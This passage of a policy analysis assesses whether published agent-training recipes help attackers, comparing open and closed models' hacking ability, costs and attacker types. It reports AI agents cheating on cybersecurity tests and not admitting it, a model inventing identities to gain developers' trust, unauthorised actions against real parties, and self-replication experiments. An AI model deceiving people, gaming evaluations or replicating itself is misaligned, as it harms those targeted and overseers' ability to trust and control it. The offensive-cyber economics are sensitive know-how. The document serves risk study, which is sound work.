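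Closed models usually reason before they answer, but providers return only a summary of that reasoning, so a student model trained on the output doesn't see the detailed steps. Javaheri and colleagues tested this defence by having a weak model write out fuller reasoning from the summaries and final answers. Using an open teacher, whose full reasoning is visible, they trained one 3-billion-parameter student on these reconstructions and another on the original reasoning. After reinforcement learning, both improved by similar amounts. They also report that simple attacks of this kind worked against commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and that they told the companies before publishing.

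That research covered mathematics, where nearly all the useful work is in the reasoning. An agent's commands are harder to hide than its reasoning because the customer's computer often has to run them. A student model can therefore learn from the teacher's commands and their results, even without seeing the reasoning behind them. It may still miss the judgement behind an unusual step, so hiding the reasoning probably gives some protection against copying difficult attacks.

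A provider can also use antidistillation sampling, which alters a teacher's output so that students learn less from it. Javaheri and colleagues tried three strengths, which reduced the teacher's performance by 10%, 30% and 86% relative to its normal level. All three made the student worse after distillation. With the two weaker settings, the difference almost disappeared after reinforcement learning, and the student ended up better than if it had never trained on the teacher's output. Only the strongest setting did lasting damage, mainly because it made the teacher itself perform very badly.

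Even the 10% loss would probably be too much to impose on paying customers. The US agencies instead recommend altering answers for suspected distillers or, as Help Net Security reports, quietly sending their requests to a weaker model. A provider could degrade answers severely if it did so only for those accounts. But it would then have to identify the right accounts, and a mistake would give a legitimate customer bad answers without warning.

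These measures work only if the provider runs the teacher. With an open-weight teacher, the developer downloads the model and generates demonstrations on its own computers, so no provider can check its account or monitor its requests. The developer can also read the teacher's full reasoning and record the probability it gave to every possible next token, which is more information than the chosen tokens alone. PrivEsc-LLM, CTF-Dojo and Cyber-Zero all took their demonstrations from open-weight models. Even the advisory's list of American models that Moonshot allegedly distilled includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI had released for anyone to download.

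The remaining obstacle is the quality of the open teacher model. GLM-5.3 already completes some attacks on the browser-engine flaws in ExploitBench, so a developer could collect demonstrations of complete attacks without access to a closed model.

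## Downloading a capable model instead of training one

An attacker who can download a good hacking agent has little reason to train one. This is the most serious objection to the claim that recipes spread dangerous agents, because that claim holds only if the attacker has no easier route. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) applies the same reasoning to closed models, arguing that by June 2026 free models were so close to the frontier that debating who should have access to Anthropic's restricted model had little point. If he is right, restricting training recipes would achieve even less than restricting access to that model.

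Ready-made agents also require very little expertise to use. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a study in which AI assistance gave people no statistically significant advantage on hacking challenges, and they almost never solved the harder ones. RAND then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's off-the-shelf coding agent, running on the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. Given simple instructions that contained no real security knowledge, it solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. Those models are closed, but four months after Opus 4.6 was released, an open model matched it on some hacking tests.

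### How far open models trail

Evaluators usually express the gap as a lag, the time between a closed model's release and the release of an open model that matches it. The UK's AISI measured this lag in July 2026 with two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, the hardest of which require ten years of security experience. Each model had five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the closed model Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier.

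The second test used simulated networks, mainly one called The Last Ones. An attack on it takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Over ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for the open models released between January and September 2025.

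CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also found the model comparable to Opus 4.6 on an index that combines several benchmarks. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, worked with ten security professionals to measure how long tasks take a human expert. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* gives Lyptus's estimate of the lag as 5.7 months.

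| Evaluator | Open model | Basis | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | 70 short tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 short tasks | 5 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Index of several benchmarks | 4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.3 | Index of several benchmarks | About 4 months |
| Barry, for Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI's index of hacking tests | 6 to 7 months |
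| Lyptus Research | Open models in general | 291 tasks | 5.7 months |

In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, the next advance after GLM-5.2. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* compares K3 with other models but doesn't give a lag in months. On The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the most capable American models reached 28.5. K3 also completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs. On ExploitBench, it scored 32% to GLM-5.2's 24%, but it never ran code of its own choosing on any of the 41 flaws. The strongest models did so on an average of 20.

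In November, the evaluation company Vals tested models on two simulated company networks and found a fairly narrow gap between an open model and a restricted one. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, which summarises a report in Wired, says that a restricted OpenAI model, GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, met about 81% of the objectives and a DeepSeek model 73%. In the harder scenario, which required breaking into one company to reach another, OpenAI's model met 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek's met 21. If the overall figures are plain averages of the two scenarios, DeepSeek's model was slightly ahead in the easier one, by about 78% to 75%. The wider gap in the harder scenario fits AISI's results, where the open models also fell further behind on longer attacks.

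### Why the lag changes with the test

How far DeepSeek V4-Pro lags depends on the tasks used to test it. It was five months behind on AISI's short tasks, but on The Last Ones it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a closed model that was seven months older and had never been at the frontier for hacking. When a model stalls on a long attack, AISI can't tell whether the model lacks the technical skill for the next step or the ability to carry out a long plan.

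Public tests may also overstate the ability of a model that has seen similar material in training. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2 was between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private software benchmark it had built. On other tasks, open models may not lag behind closed ones. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports on an experiment by the Israeli firm A Security, which generated new web applications and planted flaws in them. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in every run, more than any of five closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI. The firm didn't test any of Anthropic's models.

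How far K3 lagged also depends on the standard of success. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, completed The Last Ones in six of ten runs, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). K3 completed it once in ten runs in July. That put K3 about three months behind Mythos Preview in finishing the attack at all, but it hadn't yet caught up in reliability.

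A lag in months also depends on how fast the closed models are improving. Researchers often measure ability by a time horizon, the length of task, in a human expert's working time, that a model completes at a set success rate. If the closed models' horizon doubles every T months, then

lag ≈ T × log₂(closed horizon ÷ open horizon)

An open model with half the horizon of the best closed one is therefore T months behind. AISI's estimate of T for hacking tasks was 8 months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026. If open models' horizons had stayed the same fraction of the best closed model's, that change alone would have cut a lag of six to ten months to about three and a half to six. The measured fall to between four and seven months may therefore reflect faster progress in the best closed models rather than open models catching up. This is only a rough check, since the two estimates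 of T cover overlapping periods. In either case, defenders have less time to prepare.

The token budget in a test can make a larger difference than the lag. In the Lyptus study, GPT-5.3 Codex had a horizon of 3.1 hours with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. At the study's doubling time of 5.7 months, the extra tokens were worth about ten months of progress. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models and found no plateau, with each multiplication of the budget adding a similar amount of progress on the attacks.

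The published lags are still meaningful because evaluators give both models the same budget. When AISI raised the token limit on its short tasks to 50 million, GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro still matched the same closed models as before. But an attacker is limited by money, which buys more tokens from an open model. A 100-million-token run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. The price of one Opus run would pay for about 71 runs with V4-Pro. Those extra runs would help little if the model always stalled at the same step.

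Most of these comparisons also understate how useful an open model is to someone without special access. CAISI tested the American models with their system-level safeguards switched off, but the publicly sold versions have them on. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests in CAISI's tests, but it never refused any of ten exploit-building tasks. An attacker whom OpenAI and Anthropic haven't approved may well find an open model more useful than a closed one that is several months ahead.

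### What it takes to run one

The largest open models won't fit on a home computer. GLM-5.2 has about 743 billion parameters, and CAISI ran it at one byte per parameter, so the parameters alone need about 743 gigabytes of memory. A server with eight H200 GPUs has about 1,130 gigabytes, which leaves room for the agents' working memory. The table uses the same assumed rental price as the earlier estimates, $2 to $3 per GPU-hour.

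| Model | Memory for the parameters | Hardware | Rent per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrivEsc-LLM (4 billion parameters) | 8 GB | One consumer GPU | None, if the user owns one |
| Gemma 4 31B, compressed to half a byte per parameter | About 16 GB | One high-end consumer GPU | None, if the user owns one |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | About 160 GB | Two H200s | $4 to $6 |
| GLM-5.2 | About 743 GB | Eight H200s | $16 to $24 |

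Running GLM-5.2 around the clock for a month would therefore cost roughly $12,000 to $18,000, which is too much for most amateurs but a small expense for a well-resourced actor. Training every parameter of a model this size would need at least ten times as many GPUs. Someone who doesn't mind a company seeing the work can avoid the hardware and pay a commercial host by the token. Vals put the cost of one attempt on its networks at $2 to $3 with the DeepSeek model, compared with $17 to $46 for GPT-6 Sol.

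### Where a recipe still adds something

Anyone who trains a model also risks being overtaken by the next free release. GLM-5.2 came out on 16 June and Kimi K3 on 16 July, and Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August. A team that began a three-month training project on GLM-5.2 in June would have seen two stronger models appear before it finished. It could have waited two months and got GLM-5.3's improvements for free. The objection is therefore strongest for general hacking ability, which the leading open developers are already working on.

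The argument that attackers can download a capable model instead of training one is weaker for an attacker who needs a small model, such as one that runs on a single machine with no internet connection. Even then, the recipe should be compared with the best small model available to download. On the TU Wien team's test machines, PrivEsc-LLM succeeded in 93.3% of runs, and Gemma 4 31B without such training succeeded in 80.8%. If compression didn't hurt Gemma's performance much, both models would run on a consumer GPU, and the training would add about 12 percentage points on this one task. It would add more on a card too small for Gemma. But an intruder with a working connection to the victim's network can run a large model elsewhere and send the commands across, so few attacks will need an offline agent.

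Attackers may have a better reason to train a model when their target is unusual. A general model has probably been trained extensively on Linux and web applications, but much less on obscure industrial controllers. No model had completed AISI's seven-step simulated attack on an industrial control system until Mythos Preview did so in three of ten runs, so this kind of work was hard even for closed models. An attacker targeting such a system couldn't count on the next open model being able to attack it. To train their own, they would still have to build the practice environments and a verifier, which published recipes mostly don't supply for such targets.

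Reliability is another possible reason to train a model. K3's one success in ten is enough on a simulated network that an attacker can reset, but someone with a single chance at a real company would have a strong reason to improve those odds. A workflow built around an existing model can also improve reliability. The security company NSFOCUS built one around GLM-5.3 that incorporates its own expertise, and reports a score of 95.02% on CyberGym, compared with the 84.5% Z.ai reported for the model. If both figures are right and the test conditions were similar, the failure rate fell by about two-thirds. But a workflow may help less with a long intrusion than with CyberGym's known flaws.

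This argument assumes that developers keep releasing strong models. If they stopped, people would still have the existing weights, and further training would become one of the main ways to improve on them. Published recipes, which add almost nothing while a better model arrives every month, could then become valuable. There are slight signs of a move in that direction. Z.ai announced that it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for about two weeks and offer the most sensitive hacking functions only to verified users, according to CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*. But Z.ai did release the weights, and several other companies release strong models, so a policy change by one developer wouldn't end the supply.

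The number of such companies may depend partly on published recipes. Developers build free models with shared methods, as Prime Intellect and Z.ai both did, but the objection takes the existence of these models as given. DeepSeek also improved a model, V4 Flash, through new post-training without changing its architecture, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. A recipe could therefore help an attacker who never reads it, by helping another organisation produce the model that the attacker downloads, in a diffusion cascade of the kind Cottier described.

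The size of this effect is hard to estimate. Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot have big research teams and would probably have worked out most of the methods themselves, perhaps some months later. Recipes may matter more to smaller developers, which would have more trouble working out the methods on their own, but those developers haven't produced the leading open hacking models. The indirect route is still a better argument for the importance of recipes than the possibility of an attacker training an agent from a published paper, because it doesn't require attackers to train anything.

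### Defenders download the same models

The best evidence that open models can find flaws in real systems comes from Tenzai, an Israeli security start-up. Tenzai came first in the third-quarter ranking of HackerOne, a platform on which organisations reward outsiders for reporting weaknesses. The South Korean broadcaster SBS reports in *중 개방형 AI모델 쓴 보안업체, 해커 경쟁서 1위* that Tenzai used the open model GLM-5.2 to look for weaknesses. Metz reports in *A hacking competition shows the power of China's approach to AI* that the contest lasted three months and covered live networks belonging to government agencies, banks, hotels and airlines.

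This result avoids one weakness of the benchmarks, since nobody had planted the flaws for an agent to find. It also shows that a lag of several months needn't matter much in practice. But finding a flaw is only part of an attack, and Tenzai had permission to look, so it didn't need to avoid detection. It is also unclear how much GLM-5.2 contributed and how much Tenzai's own software and staff did.

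Defenders have some of the same reasons as attackers to prefer open models. They can keep sensitive data on their own machines and pay less. Rayan Krishnan, who runs Vals, sees the low price as a strong incentive for defenders to use them, according to The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, points out that a Chinese open model helped with the defence after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Z.ai argues for open models on behalf of small security teams and volunteer software projects, which rarely get access to restricted models such as Mythos.

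Restricted access gives approved defenders a head start. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before similar ability becomes available without the same safeguards. Four to seven months may be long enough to repair a browser that updates itself, but an organisation that replaces its equipment every ten years will still be using flawed equipment when the open models arrive.

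## Dangerous skills that lack an automatic test of success

Nearly all the evidence so far concerns hacking, which suits reinforcement learning unusually well. The same recipe may be of little help in training an agent to run a laboratory or carry out a fraud, because the published algorithms need tens of thousands of attempts and a score for each one.

### Why hacking is the easy case

Wei and colleagues argue that hacking lends itself to trial and error because it is usually clear when an attack has worked. An attacker who gets into a forbidden account or decrypts a message doesn't need an expert to confirm the success. Attempts also take few resources, and an attacker can repeat them on a private copy of the target.

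Hacking also pays. Wei and colleagues cite an estimate that ransomware alone transfers over a billion dollars a year from victims to attackers, and many companies pay rewards to outsiders who report flaws. An attempt is worth making when

p × V > c

where p is the chance of success, V is what a success earns and c is the cost of the attempt. GLM-5.1's attempts at ExploitBench cost $6.49 each. With a 1% success rate, a success would cost about $649, so any flaw worth more than that would pay for the search. Training that raises p makes every later attempt more profitable. There is legitimate money in hacking tasks too, which is why Bugcrowd can sell training environments openly.

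Even in hacking, a program can check that a break-in worked much more easily than whether a defender would have noticed it.

### Biology and chemistry

For laboratory work, a faithful environment would be a real laboratory, and the verifier would be a physical measurement. The largest trial of AI help for laboratory novices suggests how slow that would be. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work through tasks that stood in for a complex virology procedure. About half could use only the internet, and the others could also use the leading models of mid-2025 with safety classifiers switched off.

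Four people in the group with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five in the group without it (6.6%). Such small counts are weak evidence about rare successes, and the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6. People with AI also tended to get further before they got stuck. But both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which suggests that much of what they lacked was easier to learn by watching.

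The trial tested whether AI helps people, and it used models that are now old, so it can't show what an agent could learn from laboratory results. But it does show how much work those results take, since more than 20,000 hours produced 153 outcomes, nine of them successes. By comparison, a single training step in *Nemotron-Cascade 2*'s software-repair stage uses 2,048 attempts. Laboratory automation could save much of the labour, but living material would still take time to grow.

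Grading written plans is much faster than laboratory testing. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes tests in which a language model scores laboratory plans out of ten, and the institute confirmed in a real laboratory that some of the plans were workable. It also found that the odds of writing a feasible plan were 4.7 times as high for non-experts with AI as for those with only the internet. Hong and colleagues found no difference nearly that large in the laboratory. A model trained to score well with such a grader would get better at writing plans that look right, which may help an inexperienced person only a little.

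The evidence is mixed. AISI says that in its internal studies, novices have succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with AI help, and those who used the model more did better. Hong and colleagues looked for the same link on one of their tasks and didn't find it. AISI hasn't yet published enough detail to explain the difference.

Hong and colleagues note that existing biology benchmarks mostly test factual knowledge and short computer tasks. When OpenAI trained gpt-oss on biology questions, most of the gain came from web browsing and from the model no longer refusing to answer. AISI also tests chemistry with written questions, where a good answer doesn't guarantee a physical result either.

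### Autonomous replication

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines autonomous replication as an agent deploying a complete, working copy of itself, including its weights and software, on other machines without human supervision. This skill is much closer to hacking, because a program can check whether the copy runs, and a developer can reset a simulated network as in a hacking exercise.

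The UK AI Security Institute's RepliBench tests the separate steps of self-replication, such as buying computing power or passing an identity check, but not the whole chain. It uses simulated payment and cloud services where possible. On 11 of its 20 evaluations, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They were best at obtaining money and computing power, and worse at installing themselves on new machines and staying there. These figures are over a year old, so current models may well do better.

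In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), the safety group Palisade Research told models to break into another computer on a controlled network and copy themselves onto it, and some succeeded. Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* reports objections from Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security. The researchers had planted the flaws that the models exploited, and he thinks the results would look far less alarming on a network with even moderate monitoring. He also points out that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for each new copy would be very conspicuous. That objection is weaker for an 8-gigabyte model like PrivEsc-LLM, but such a small model is much less likely to manage the rest of the task.

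Nobody has shown the whole process working over a long period. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review from October, compares two 2025 studies that point in opposite directions and finds that neither demonstrated sustained replication through realistic obstacles, such as acquiring resources while evading detection. Those obstacles are also the hardest to turn into training tasks. A simulated bank may be easier to fool than a real one, and a realistic test of whether a copy survives for months would take months.

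There is less public training material for replication than for hacking. *SOCK* (2025), which introduces a replication benchmark, says earlier experiments weren't released in a form that others could standardise and build on. But the break-in stage of replication is ordinary hacking, so anyone training an agent for it could use the published hacking resources.

### Persuasion and fraud

A training environment for persuasion needs someone to persuade. Researchers can ask people for their opinion before and after a conversation and use the change as a score, but each conversation costs money.

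They can reduce that cost by training a second model to predict people's reactions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations with real people to predict how far a reply will shift someone's opinion. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model then wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and the reward model chose one. This raised the average shift in opinion from about 6 to about 9 percentage points, enough to match or beat the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger model. Supervised fine-tuning on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations had no clear effect, so imitation helped much less here than it did for PrivEsc-LLM.

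Collecting that many conversations would take about 8,400 hours of people's time, at the study's average of nine minutes each. At an assumed £12 an hour, this would cost roughly £100,000, which a well-resourced actor could afford. The code and replication materials are public.

However, the reward model was used only to choose among replies, not to train the Llama model's weights. Full reinforcement learning would optimize much harder against the reward model's predictions and could teach a model to exploit their errors, as GLM-5 did with its slide-layout checks. Even this mild selection lowered the share of accurate claims by about two percentage points.

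A score taken right after a conversation may also reward persuasion that fades. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI shifted opinions by 12.9 points immediately after the conversation, among participants the researchers later recontacted. Five to ten months later, the effect was 1.9 points. Someone who wants lasting influence would have to wait months to measure it.

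Fraud has a clear test of success, because the money either arrives or it doesn't, and the proceeds could pay for more attempts. But an attacker can't reset a real victim, and each failure risks a report to the police or the bank. Simulated victims would make practice easier, much as Cyber-Zero's simulated computer did. They would be useful only if real people react the same way, though, and people are probably harder to simulate than a command line.

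### Automated AI research

Some AI research has a clear automatic test of success. For example, an agent can change a training method, run it and compare the score on a test set. Software tasks and training frameworks are also plentiful, so published resources cover much of the daily work of AI research. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of autonomous research systems, cites a project on autonomously post-training a 30-billion-parameter model and a benchmark for reproducing machine-learning research.

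The attempts are the expensive part. Training PrivEsc-LLM, a very small model, cost about $121. If each attempt by a research agent included one such run, 80,000 attempts would cost about $9.7 million. Experiments that finish in minutes would cost far less, but their results may not hold at a larger scale or under other conditions, as INTELLECT-3 reports for GSPO.

Judging whether an idea is new or important is harder than comparing scores, and agents can also cheat to raise their scores. AISI ran five leading models through 475 cybersecurity tests each, and all five cheated on some of them, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). AISI warns that successful cheating is especially dangerous in fields where success is hard to verify, such as AI safety research. Reinforcement learning on a weak measure of research quality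 could make this worse by rewarding any cheating the verifier missed.

### Whether general training carries over

The lack of an automatic test for a skill matters less if training on code and computer use improves that skill anyway. Within hacking, training GLM-5.3 to find flaws seems to have similarly improved its ability to exploit them. The 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues tested persuasion, which is further from code, using general models that had instructions but no training for persuasion. These models beat elite debaters by 4.6 points. In a charity fundraising task, Claude Opus 4.6 increased the average donation from a £1 bonus by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

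That result shows specialised training isn't necessary, but not that training on code produced the skill. The models' advantage came largely from how much information they could write. After the researchers had coached the debaters and limited one model to human speed and message length, the model only tied with them. The earlier study by Hackenburg and colleagues is better evidence that post-training matters. Two versions of GPT-4o that the researchers believed to be the same size differed by 3.5 points in persuasiveness, more than twice the gain they would expect from ten times the pretraining compute. OpenAI hasn't said what it changed between the versions, so the cause could have been training on conversation.

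Agents built for technical work can also try to manipulate people without being told to. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute ran a hacking challenge 122 times with some safety filters switched off. According to its *Incident Report*, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 runs. Eastern Eye's *When Anthropic and OpenAI crossed the line* reports that Anthropic's Mythos created false identities and tried to win the trust of software developers, although nobody had told it to deceive people. The attempts failed, so they are much weaker evidence that a model is good at manipulation than that it will try it.

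Skills seem to transfer much less reliably to physical work. The models in the biology trial already did well on written tests, but the people using them still rarely finished the work. In small models, skills also transfer poorly between closely related computer tasks, as Muzsai and colleagues found when they trained one such model on ciphers.

If broad training does carry over to these skills, an outsider can get the benefit by downloading a finished model, so transfer is a better reason to worry about strong open-weight models than about recipes.

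The table ranks the domains by how much of a published agent-training recipe someone could reuse without inventing a new way to score attempts, not by danger. Replication and AI research could easily swap places.

| Rank | Domain | Automatic test of success | Speed and cost of feedback | Public training material | How directly a recipe applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hacking | Strong for break-ins, weak for stealth | Minutes to hours; often cheap | Frameworks, environments and trajectories | Directly |
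| 2 | Autonomous replication | Strong for making a copy, weak for long-term survival | Hours in simulation; months for survival | Some tests, plus hacking resources | Directly for the break-in, partly for the rest |
| 3 | Automated AI research | Strong for test scores, weak for the value of an idea | Minutes to weeks; expensive at scale | Plenty for coding, less for research | Partly |
| 4 | Persuasion and fraud | Opinion surveys, predicted reactions or money received | Minutes per conversation; months for lasting effects | Code for a persuasion reward model | Only with a new source of scores |
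| 5 | Biology and chemistry | Physical measurement; text graders are a weak substitute | Days to weeks; expensive | Mostly written tests | Hardly at all for physical work |

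## Which attackers would gain from a published recipe

Many attackers may have no use for a training recipe, even in hacking, where recipes apply most directly. Some couldn't carry out the training, and others have easier ways to get a capable agent. RAND's operational capacity (OC) scale helps to separate these groups by sorting hacking operations into five levels according to the people, time and money behind them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) takes the scale from an earlier RAND report on protecting model weights and applies it to the theft of training methods.

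The staff and budget figures below are RAND's. Each level describes a single operation, so an organisation's total budget can be far larger. The scale doesn't mention spyware firms, so their level is an inference. Everything in the last two columns is also an inference.

| Attacker | RAND level | Staff and budget for one operation | Access to GPUs (inferred) | Likely use of AI (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
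| Individuals | OC1 to OC2 | One person for days or weeks; $1,000 to $10,000 | A consumer card or a few rented GPUs | Prompt a closed model or download a small open one |
| Small criminal groups | OC2 to OC3 | Up to ten people for weeks or months; $10,000 to $1 million | Rented servers, some on stolen accounts | Prompt a closed model or run an open one, perhaps fine-tuned to stop refusals |
| Ransomware organisations | OC3 | Ten professionals for several months; up to $1 million | Dozens of GPUs, rented through intermediaries | Run a large open model privately and fine-tune it for repeated jobs |
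| Contractors and spyware firms | OC3 to OC4 (inferred) | Ten to 100 people for months or a year; $1 million to $10 million | A cluster of their own or an openly rented one | Fine-tune open models; possibly reinforcement learning for a product they sell repeatedly |
| Middle-ranking states | OC4 | 100 people for a year; up to $10 million | A national or rented cluster, where export controls allow | Fine-tune open models; possibly reinforcement learning for priority targets |
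| Leading cyber powers | OC4 to OC5 | 100 to 1,000 people for a year or more; $10 million to $1 billion | Large clusters, including those of domestic AI companies | Any of these |

Some attackers could afford to follow a published recipe but might lack the skills. The $121 training run for PrivEsc-LLM is within the budget of an OC1 operation. But RAND's OC1 attacker is one person with limited security experience and a few days to spare, who would struggle to set up the run and even more to repair it. A project like INTELLECT-3, at roughly $1.5 million to $2.2 million, costs more than an OC3 operation and much less than the top of OC4. A ransomware organisation could still afford it by spreading the cost over several operations that use the trained model. Staff may be a bigger problem, because the ten professionals in RAND's description are security specialists who may never have trained a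 model.

### Whether the middle gains most

Attackers of middling ability should gain the most from a published recipe if weaker ones can't use it and stronger ones don't need it. The claim that weak attackers can't use a recipe has good support. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that a stolen training recipe is valuable only to an actor with enough compute, data and engineering talent to carry it out, and the same must be true of a published one.

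The most capable attackers, organisations with large research staffs, would probably work out the method themselves, so publication would save them some months. They could also steal it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider training methods harder to protect than model weights, partly because an employee can reveal a valuable idea in a short conversation. Their experts thought that even OC1 attackers could get such ideas by some routes, including exposed passwords and former employees. A recipe could therefore reach attackers even if its developer never publishes it.

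The resources an attacker needs to use a published recipe are probably shrinking. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues single out post-training methods as cheap and simple enough for small teams, or even individuals, to use to strengthen public base models. Coding agents can also do some of the engineering. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used Claude to help develop its reinforcement learning environments. A criminal group could ask a model for similar help.

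Attackers below the band could also benefit without training anything. Someone who can't use a recipe might sell it to someone who can, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out, and a group that trained a good agent could rent it to others. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe expects a black market in access to privately hosted open models, like those for malware and stolen passwords. If that market develops, one competent trainer could supply many attackers who know nothing about training.

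The upper limit on which attackers would gain is also unclear, because a government's hacking unit may not have access to its country's best AI researchers. Two groups that Anthropic links to the Chinese and Russian states ran their operations on Claude, although both presumably had the money for a more private model. A published recipe could help such a unit even if a national laboratory already knew the method.

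Within the band, contractors and spyware firms seem the most likely to gain from a published recipe. They sell the same kind of break-in many times, so they can recover the cost of training, and their customers pay for secrecy. They can also buy the products they attack and practise on them, which would give them much of the practice environment that public recipes usually leave out.

In one of Anthropic's cases, an attacker already had most of a reinforcement learning setup. A Chinese-speaking group ran AI agents around the clock to look for unknown flaws in security products and network equipment. The agents proposed a flaw, wrote an attack, tested it on a laboratory copy of the product and revised it until it worked. The group kept the successful attacks and didn't use the results to update a model. It couldn't have updated Claude's weights, but it could have used the same laboratory to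 train an open-weight model. However, one of its workflows produced just over a dozen possible new flaws in a month, far too few to train on without easier tasks or partial credit.

In another case, a Russian group had agents monitor whether security products detected its malware and rebuild any that was detected, until the products no longer raised an alarm. This shows that one part of stealth can be tested automatically, which weakens the objection that attackers are hard to train by trial and error because programs can't easily check for stealth. The test doesn't cover whether a human defender would notice strange behaviour on the network.

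The middle-band claim therefore seems right about who would gain most, as long as the band isn't treated as fixed. That doesn't mean the gain is large, because the same organisations can download GLM-5.3 and start work the same day.

### A criminal group's choice

Suppose a ransomware group of ten wants an agent for privilege escalation, the job PrivEsc-LLM was trained to do. The group expects 5,000 successful escalations a year, and an engineer costing $8,000 a month would need two months to train a small agent. The other figures come from the TU Wien team's tests and the rental prices used earlier.

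| Option | Cost in the first year | Success rate in the tests | Who can log the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, through an account | About $880 | 100% | Anthropic |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, through a commercial host | About $25 | 99.2% | The host |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, on two rented H200s for 500 hours | $2,000 to $3,000 | 99.2% | No model provider |
| A small agent trained by the group | About $16,100, nearly all of it wages | 93.3% | No model provider |

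Training makes no financial sense for this group. It would save about 17 cents per success compared with Opus, so the group would need more than 90,000 successes, or over 18 years of work, to recover the cost, and the commercial host is cheaper still.

Secrecy is a better reason to avoid a provider. Saxe describes the drawback of using a closed model as "hiding in a panopticon", because the provider can examine the logs after an attack and expose the attacker's methods and targets. For example, Anthropic learned from its investigation of the Chinese-speaking group that two members were undergraduates in Hunan and that one was applying for an offensive hacking job. Criminals who buy access from a discount reseller also risk fraud. One group advertised cheap Claude access, but secretly passed the requests to a different model and stole its customers' login details.

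But the ransomware group can avoid provider logs by running DeepSeek privately, without training anything. Training its own agent would be worthwhile only if the agent had to work inside a victim's network with no outside connection. Even then, the group could download PrivEsc-LLM. Training would remain the most expensive option even if a recipe halved the engineer's time.

The answer can change if the target is unusual. Suppose the group has found a kind of business equipment that open models attack successfully only 5% of the time, and that it can practise on its own copy. It knows of 20 victims, expects $100,000 from each success and gets one attempt at each. A trained agent with a 50% success rate would bring in an extra

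(0.50 − 0.05) × 20 × $100,000 = $900,000

If the training project costs $300,000 and has a 30% chance of working, the group should expect to lose $30,000 on it. If a published recipe raises the chance to 50%, the group should expect to gain $150,000. It would then build the attack tool only if it had the recipe.

These numbers are invented, and small changes to them undo the result. If the next open model succeeds 40% of the time without special training, the extra income falls to $200,000 and even a project that was certain to work would lose money. A group in this position needs a target that is valuable, hard for current models, easy to copy and likely to stay that way for months. A spyware firm's business fits these conditions better than a typical ransomware group's.

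### What attackers have done so far

The best-documented campaign involved no model training. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that the company detected in September 2025, named GTG-1002 and attributed to the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

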